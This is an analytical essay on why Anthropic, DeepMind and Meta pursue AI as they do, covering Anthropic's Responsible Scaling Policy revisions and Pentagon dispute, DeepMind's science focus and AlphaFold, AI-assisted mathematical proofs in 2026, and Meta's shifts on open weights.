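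Fear of authoritarian states makes Anthropic's promise about the pessimistic scenario harder to keep. A lab that fears losing to China as well as causing an accident may respond to signs of danger in its models by trying to stay ahead instead of stopping. The two fears conflict most when the evidence is unclear, because if AI were plainly uncontrollable, it would hardly matter who built it first.

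### Would someone less careful build it anyway?

Amodei defends founding Anthropic by arguing that several groups can build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they build it, and a careful lab can reduce it overall. Some invented numbers, meant only as an illustration, help to test this argument.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful lab. If the lab exists, it has a one-in-three chance of leading when it matters. The risk falls to 10% if it leads and stays at 20% if it doesn't. The average risk is then one third of 10% plus two thirds of 20%, or about 16.7%, so the lab reduces the risk by about 3.3 percentage points.

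This leaves out how another strong competitor affects everyone's speed. If faster racing adds more than about 3.3 percentage points of risk no matter who leads, then founding the careful lab has made the world more dangerous, even if the lab is sincere and is the best one to have in front.

Nobody can measure the 20%, the 10% or the risk added by racing, because there is no world without Anthropic to compare with. The chance of leading is a little easier to judge, since people can see who is ahead today, though not who will be ahead at the decisive moment. The result is also sensitive to these guesses. If the careful lab only reduces the risk to 18% when it leads, the break-even falls to about 0.7 points.

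Amodei would add another benefit, which he calls the race to the top, where he hopes one lab's safety practices push its rivals to adopt similar ones. If rivals copied enough to cut the risk when they lead from 20% to 18%, the break-even in the original example would rise to about 4.7 points.

To get rivals to copy a responsible practice, Amodei asks recruits who joined because of it to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races.

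### Claude held back, then in front

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude about a year later, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which is good evidence that belief shaped its early strategy. The sacrifice is easy to overrate in hindsight, because few people in 2022 expected such a product to become so popular, and even OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. The restraint also did little to slow the race if Mallaby is right that a false rumour of an Anthropic launch hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

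Anthropic's caution about the frontier did not last. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people in the AI safety community complained that the company's leaders had earlier assured them it would not push the frontier forward. Publicly, Anthropic had committed to less. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That policy did not prevent it from selling a better model than its competitors'.

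By October 2026 Amodei was openly arguing that a company can drive the race to the top far more effectively from the frontier than from behind it, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A month later he acknowledged that a leader pulls others up more strongly but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He added that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

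So Anthropic's reasoning had shifted from studying models near the frontier to influencing the industry by leading it. Its market position had also moved toward the front, which makes it hard to tell whether the new belief produced the strategy or followed it.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The policy made if-then commitments. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above largely for later.

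Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable, and to pause if those measures weren't ready.

But the promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points to a footnote that originally allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover a rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

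### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and dropped the promise. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the RSP would work and judged how each had turned out.

| What Anthropic had hoped for | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as conditions for training and launching models | It worked: staff built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons |
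| Rivals would adopt similar policies, in a race to the top | It worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and the ideas informed new laws |
| Models crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risks, and so persuade other companies and governments to act | It mostly failed: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed |
| By the time safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would see the danger and help | It had not happened: governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards might be impossible without collective action |

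Biology shows how the thresholds failed. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest levels of security, which would protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, were not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

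Anthropic replaced the old structure with a list of safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its most dangerous internal models as well as public ones.

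Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research), and clear evidence shows that no rival will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every rival with such a model can make that strong argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

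Neither promise covers a close race against even one careless rival, which is the situation that people who worry about racing fear most.

Anthropic argued that one lab cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. Another reason, which Williams and Freund also report, was that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

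Those arguments follow from the frontier-safety thesis, but Anthropic could have made most of them in 2023, when it already had competitors. It changed the policy when the old rules were about to become harder to meet. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have required a formal case for safety. But it said that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The company said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

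Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. On balance they came round to it, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred candour to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review of its reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reports. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks like the RSP, so imitation could lower safety standards as well as raise them.

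### Later versions, and an actual pause

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

The most consequential change may be the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It concerns the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. In that case, it reasoned, there would be no strong reason to expect further acceleration. This reading is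 defensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that heavy use of AI in research need not trigger the remaining promises to delay.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. No rule required the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens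 it had already moved.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was a real disadvantage, but Anthropic could handle it more easily than most labs because its Fable 5.2 had just led the main public ranking. Investors did not mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened.

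As part of a plan for federal regulation, Amodei also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. This is the collective-action argument again, because Amodei is asking all labs to accept a delay several times longer than Anthropic will take alone.

### Critics and replies

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These critics argue that a lab with excellent models and a good reputation can bring self-improving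 AI closer than a careless lab could.

Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, made a more detailed case in October. His nine complaints included Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Claude already leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks. He also objected to the new RSP and to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

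In reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had handled some matters badly, including the bill, and defended the RSP changes as necessary flexibility. He said the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He also said Anthropic had lost money by supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, filtering biology questions aggressively, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

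Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons. The list is decent evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it doesn't address the harm in the break-even example, which comes from speed. Custom chips and vast computing deals may be normal for the industry, but they are how a lab speeds up a race, and the lab's sincerity doesn't necessarily reduce that effect.

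### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The two sides later fell out over how the military could use Claude. S&P Global reported that Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of American citizens or in autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses". Amodei had warned in January against democracies turning AI on their own people, and in February he refused to give way.

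President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from certain contracts if the company might expose military systems to an enemy. According to Gulf Times, the government had never used the underlying law against an American company. Anthropic sued in March. According to Fortune (2026), the military had reportedly been using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran, and Hegseth allowed six months to phase it out.

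An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic was demanding a veto over things the military could not do anyway, because Pentagon policy already restricted autonomous weapons, and that nobody had elected Amodei to run military operations. But if the existing rules were enough, the Pentagon would have given up little by writing them into the contract. The question of who should decide is harder, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the government's action unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it was calling a saboteur (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing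 military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic's only certain loss was its business with the Defense Department, which could go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. In court papers described by TechRound, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of expected revenue from Pentagon-related work was at risk in 2026, and up to $5 billion in sales if the government scared off other customers. Its commercial chief wrote that customers had paused negotiations or cancelled meetings. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was asking the court for protection. The worst-case estimate evidently didn't deter investors, as Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity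 first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

When Amodei first refused, he could not have been sure the penalty would be so heavy, because the government had never used this law that way. What he did afterwards is stronger evidence of his beliefs. Once the government had imposed the label and customers were hesitating, a founder interested only in money would have had a strong reason to settle, with billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic instead went to court, and after losing in September it said it was considering a further appeal.

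## DeepMind and science as the purpose of AI

DeepMind is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founders did not start it in reaction to another lab. When Demis Hassabis looked for investors in 2010, his business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He explained in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced that "everything else" meant the big questions in science. The plan confused the few British investors he could find.

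### What the three founders wanted

Hassabis's favourite subject at school was physics, but he decided there were too many big questions to answer in one lifetime, so he set out to build a tool to help scientists answer all of them. Before DeepMind he had been a chess prodigy, designed video games, run a games studio that failed, and taken a doctorate in neuroscience. The IEEE Micro *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography traces DeepMind's unusual form to this background. Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence, felt at home in start-ups and found academic science too slow.

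He also values knowledge for its own sake. He told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was "to draw closer to what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence may have designed the world. CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, quotes this alongside Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so he probably relied heavily on Hassabis's account of himself. Hassabis's earlier career offers some independent support, since he chose to do a neuroscience doctorate, which was unlikely to make him rich quickly.

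Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met, according to the Millicosm *Book review*. The LessWrong *Book review* says Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who commands humanity's forces against aliens. Its reviewer thinks Hassabis is wrong to try to be both Einstein and Ender, because steering the arrival of AGI is a full-time job.

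Shane Legg brought to DeepMind a precise idea of what it was building. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's performance across every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. A program that plays only chess scores poorly, however well it plays, while one that can learn many games does better. Legg also worried about the result, and in a 2011 interview, three years before Google bought the company, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

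Mustafa Suleyman cared most about who would oversee the technology. He was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google to accept an ethics and safety board. He has since left and now leads a group at Microsoft.

### One team, out of sight

Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build safe superintelligence. He hoped for a singleton, a single project with decisive control over advanced AI. A team with no rivals could stop and test each step for as long as it liked.

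Hassabis said at Stanford that, given the choice, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together, where the best researchers could criticise each other's ideas. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but in the meantime the project could have used parts of the technology in specialised systems to cure diseases.

Unlike a secluded research centre, CERN answers to governments and publishes its findings, so outsiders can check its work. A secret team has to ask everyone to trust its leader, and Hassabis could not get that trust even from Musk and Hoffman, who attended the only meeting of his safety board and later helped start OpenAI.

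Hassabis now describes the race that followed as a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to one that releases its model without doing so. His July 2026 proposal for a standards body is a more modest attempt to get the labs to cooperate.

Hassabis has another objection to leaving AI to Silicon Valley. *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a London event where he said the people making AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." An international project would address that concern, but a secluded team under him would mostly have moved the concentration of power to London.

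### The sale to Google

DeepMind was short of money within a few years. By late 2012, Peter Thiel, its first major investor, was unwilling to invest more, reportedly because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked raising money and wanted to get back to research.

Facebook, Google and Musk all tried to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In January 2014 Hassabis sold to Google for about $500 million, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He told the magazine he knew they were in some ways underselling, but that Google's enormous computing power would speed up the work.

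Hassabis turned down a higher offer and gave a belief about AI as his reason. Because this was a sacrifice, it is better evidence than the business plan. But he may have had few ways to continue without selling. The IEEE Micro reviewer finds it hard to imagine an alternative, because London had so few investors with enough money and patience for a project like this. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent companies, though with difficulty. However, they raised their billions in 2019 or later, when AI researchers had much more to show investors.

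Hassabis asked for computing power, but his conditions also included some independence from Google and a headquarters in London, according to AI Book Review's *Book review*. Google also agreed to the ethics and safety board. DeepMind stayed in London, but the board met only once, which left DeepMind without the outside oversight its founders had wanted.

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. They asked for a separate legal structure, like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who took a shorter-term view of AI's potential. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Google had little reason to agree, since it already owned DeepMind and paid for its research,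 and the founders had no shares left to bargain with.

### How Hassabis chooses a problem

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) sets out three tests that Hassabis applies to scientific problems. The problem should involve too many possible combinations to try one by one. There should be enough data to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more. There should also be a clear measure of success that shows whether the system is getting closer to a solution. Among problems that pass, he prefers those whose solution would open up new areas of research.

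The board game Go is well suited to AI because it has about 10^170 possible positions, a program can produce as much data as it needs by playing itself, and the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only the most promising ones. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, and Hassabis began the AlphaFold project as soon as his team returned.

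These tests rule out many of the questions that drew Hassabis to science. Nobody has a large dataset on the nature of time, or a way to score theories of consciousness. He hopes AGI will help with those questions, which is why he wanted to build a general system as well as specialised ones.

### AlphaFold

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape, usually within milliseconds. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists need to know it to understand diseases and design drugs. About fifty years before AlphaFold, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen suggested that scientists should be able to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. But an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, and checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

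Over several decades, structural biologists had worked out the shapes of about 150,000 proteins with expensive equipment, sometimes spending years on one. That was fewer than one in a thousand of the 200 million known proteins. Hassabis recalled that most people thought it would take at least another 10 or 20 years to get enough data and good enough methods.

AlphaFold 2 learned from those 150,000 structures. It also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network uses such clues to propose a shape, refines it several times and estimates how reliable each part is. It can do this in seconds.

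In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct positions. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers consider about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. This is strong evidence that the method works, since DeepMind could not have tuned it to unpublished answers.

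DeepMind then predicted the shapes of all 200 million proteins and published them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

Hassabis told Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, that the protein structures AlphaFold had predicted would have been "hugely valuable to keep proprietary". He gave them away because one organisation could use only a fraction of them, and because AlphaFold had learned from data that other scientists had made public. Google's executives agreed readily. Releasing the structures brought Google prestige and probably helped it recruit scientists, so the net cost is hard to estimate. But few companies seeking revenue would have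 started with protein folding, and this is some of the best evidence that Hassabis's beliefs shaped DeepMind's strategy.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept a way to profit from the work by spinning out Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, to design drugs. A protein's shape is only a small part of what a drug designer needs to know, so Isomorphic also builds systems to predict where a compound will bind and what it will do. By February 2026 it had 17 drug programmes and partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Some of its cancer drugs were in early preclinical testing, and Hassabis hoped to start moving towards human trials by the end of the year.

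DeepMind shared the next version less freely. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs, which makes it more useful to Isomorphic. When the two companies published it in May 2024, they withheld the code and gave researchers only a restricted website. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use only. Hassabis had the same beliefs about science as in 2020, but he now also ran a drug company whose competitors could have used the system.

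He also wants Isomorphic's profits to support science. He says that if designing a drug becomes cheap enough, the company could earn money from diseases common in rich countries and find cures for neglected diseases without needing a return.

### Wartime

DeepMind's preference for science over engineering set it back. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", while OpenAI revered its engineers. DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve as they grew larger, a mistake connected with its bet on reinforcement learning, and fell behind for a while after about 2019. Hassabis says the only big scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, learned language from the internet without acting in the world. Researchers at Google Brain, Google's other AI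 lab, had helped invent the transformer in 2017.

In spring 2023, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind that April and put Hassabis in charge. Even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects, he told Fortune, so the combined lab concentrated on one family of models, Gemini.

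Hassabis says he is proud of "getting the shipping culture going". He calls Google DeepMind Google's engine room, and thinks it took a year or 18 months to reorganise the company so that new models could reach Search, YouTube and Chrome quickly. The effort helped Google commercially. The launch of Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI to declare a "code red", and Google won a major deal with Apple.

Hassabis's strategy changed when ChatGPT changed the market, but his stated beliefs stayed the same. In 2026 he still said that he would have preferred a slower, CERN-like project, and he told a London audience that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race. This is evidence against the idea that his beliefs determine what DeepMind does, at least when they conflict with Google's need to compete.

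The competition also changed what DeepMind published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had added checks before publication and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google had published the transformer, and OpenAI had used it to build the product that threatened Google's search business. A delay would slow the spread of methods that rivals could use in their own models, while still allowing DeepMind to publish research like AlphaFold.

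DeepMind kept working on new ideas, but it had less freedom to choose projects for their scientific interest alone. In an interview transcript that Versolexis published, Hassabis says about half its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics fits Hassabis's three tests unusually well. There are endless possible arguments, models can generate their own practice problems, and a proof-checking language such as Lean can verify each step. All three leading labs have taken advantage of this.

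| Date in 2026 | Who | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI | Local smoothing conjecture (1991), about how sharply waves can focus | Proved |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Riemann hypothesis (1859), about the distribution of prime numbers | Proved |
| 25 November | Google Research and DeepMind | How fast an ordinary computer can provably factor large numbers | First improvement in the general bound since 1992 |
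| 2 December | DeepMind | Cohen–Lenstra prediction (1984) for the prime 5 | Proved |
| 2 December | Anthropic | Invariant subspace problem, about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces | Answered no, with a counterexample |

DeepMind's December result concerns how numbers break into factors. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but this can fail when square roots are included. For example, if √−5 is included, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails. For a chosen prime p, they count the elements of the group for which combining p copies gives the identity, the element that leaves any other unchanged when combined with it.

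In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for any odd prime, the average count over all imaginary quadratic fields (number systems like the one in the example) is exactly 2. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had settled the case of 3 in 1971. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that for 5, mathematicians could not show that the average was finite. A finite average requires the total count for fields up to size X to grow no faster than X, but the best bound, from 2000, allowed it to grow slightly faster than X^(5/4). DeepMind proved that the average is exactly 2.

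Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports on a second paper, which shows that class numbers (the sizes of class groups) are divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

A week earlier, Cogentic had produced six papers with no help from a mathematician beyond the initial prompt, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. One gives a factoring method proven to run in the same general speed class as the fastest method in practical use, whose own speed had rested on unproven assumptions. The new method is no use for breaking codes because a constant in its running time is far too large. Google posted the papers without a press release (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*).

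Anthropic can point to equally important mathematics. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Anthropic's model constructed a transformation that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed checks by three separate programs.

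The Riemann proof is even more famous. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he had guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge and a colleague at New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid motion, that was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

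A lab can want such results without sharing Hassabis's view of science. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee told Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but it raised the share of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. As the post's title suggests, Anthropic treated the result partly as a measure of what its model could do. Difficult proofs also impress customers and investors, and a lab can get them from a general model it was going to build anyway.

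DeepMind built AlphaFold as a specialised system for one scientific problem, not as a chatbot to sell. That makes it much better evidence of a scientific motive than the Cohen–Lenstra proof. DeepMind's work in mathematics no longer sets it apart from its rivals, though its long record in biology still does.

Hassabis has also set a higher standard, which none of these proofs meets. He thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder for AI than solving a difficult problem. AI has now helped prove that conjecture, but Riemann came up with it in 1859. Hassabis suggests training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

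He is also dissatisfied with the record in applied science. He said at Stanford that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" and that people in AI should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer".

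## Meta and the case for open weights

Hassabis and Amodei each hoped a careful team would reach powerful AI first. Mark Zuckerberg thinks no team should be trusted with it alone, and that powerful AI is safe only if nearly everyone has it. Meta gave away the weights of its best models for about two years. It then closed its best models, and has since reopened some weaker ones.

### Two reasons to publish

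Meta's openness came from two people with different reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, set up the company's AI research lab in 2013 and had its staff publish their papers and code, as academics do. He believed that science advances fastest when anyone can check a result and build on it. He also thought fears that AI would cause human extinction were misplaced. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat, and he doubted that language models would lead to one. If he is right, publishing a language model's weights does not risk human extinction.

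LeCun had a political reason too. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and compared the need for many different assistants to the need for a varied press.

In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave largely commercial reasons for releasing Llama, Meta's family of open models. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and he complained that Apple taxed developers, applied arbitrary rules and blocked features Meta wanted to offer. He did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also argued that if many firms built on Llama, chip makers and programmers would adapt their products to it, giving Meta better and cheaper tools. He said Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them.

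Meta could release Llama's weights because it did not sell access to models. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue," Zuckerberg wrote, in a passage quoted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one recent quarter, according to PPC Land.

Suppose outside engineers find a way to run an open model 5% more cheaply, and a company spends $10 billion a year running it. The company would save $500 million a year. If it never charged for access, it would give up no revenue to get that saving. A lab that depends on selling access would be worse off, despite the same saving, if free copies reduced its annual profit from sales by more than $500 million.

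### From Llama to Muse

Meta first released LLaMA in February 2023, but only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone leaked the weights on the forum 4chan, and volunteers soon had the model running on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to complain. Meta nevertheless let most businesses use Llama 2 for free that July. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a handful of Meta's largest rivals, had to ask permission. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models.

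Meta came closest to the frontier with Llama 3 in 2024. The largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, came out the same day as Zuckerberg's letter, 71 days after a public closed model first reached the same score in Raschka's comparison. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Many found it weaker than they expected from its published scores, and Meta turned out to have entered a popular ranking with a specially tuned version that differed from the public one.

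Zuckerberg responded by setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and spending heavily on recruits. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan recalls that Zuckerberg had already said on a 2024 podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to release openly.

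The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept its weights closed. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* called this the end of the Llama era, but Meta partly reversed course within four months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Did Meta release the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | No |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Not at launch, but Meta promised to five days later |
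| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Yes, under a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | No |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Yes, under Meta's own licence with commercial limits |

Muse Glimmer is a small, 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger one. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed its licence as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones. Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK points out in Saini (2026), *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, that the model is still not fully open source because Meta did not release the training data and code.

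Muse Spark Open is far bigger, with 816 billion parameters, though two top-end Mac desktops can hold it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training that Meta added because the weights would be public. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that no American open model matched it at the time, but ranked it behind two Chinese ones. He suspects the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training, which would have lowered its score by only about a point.

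Lambert's main complaint is about the licence. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", companies above a certain revenue need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it, and users must accept a list of forbidden uses. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may train other models on them.

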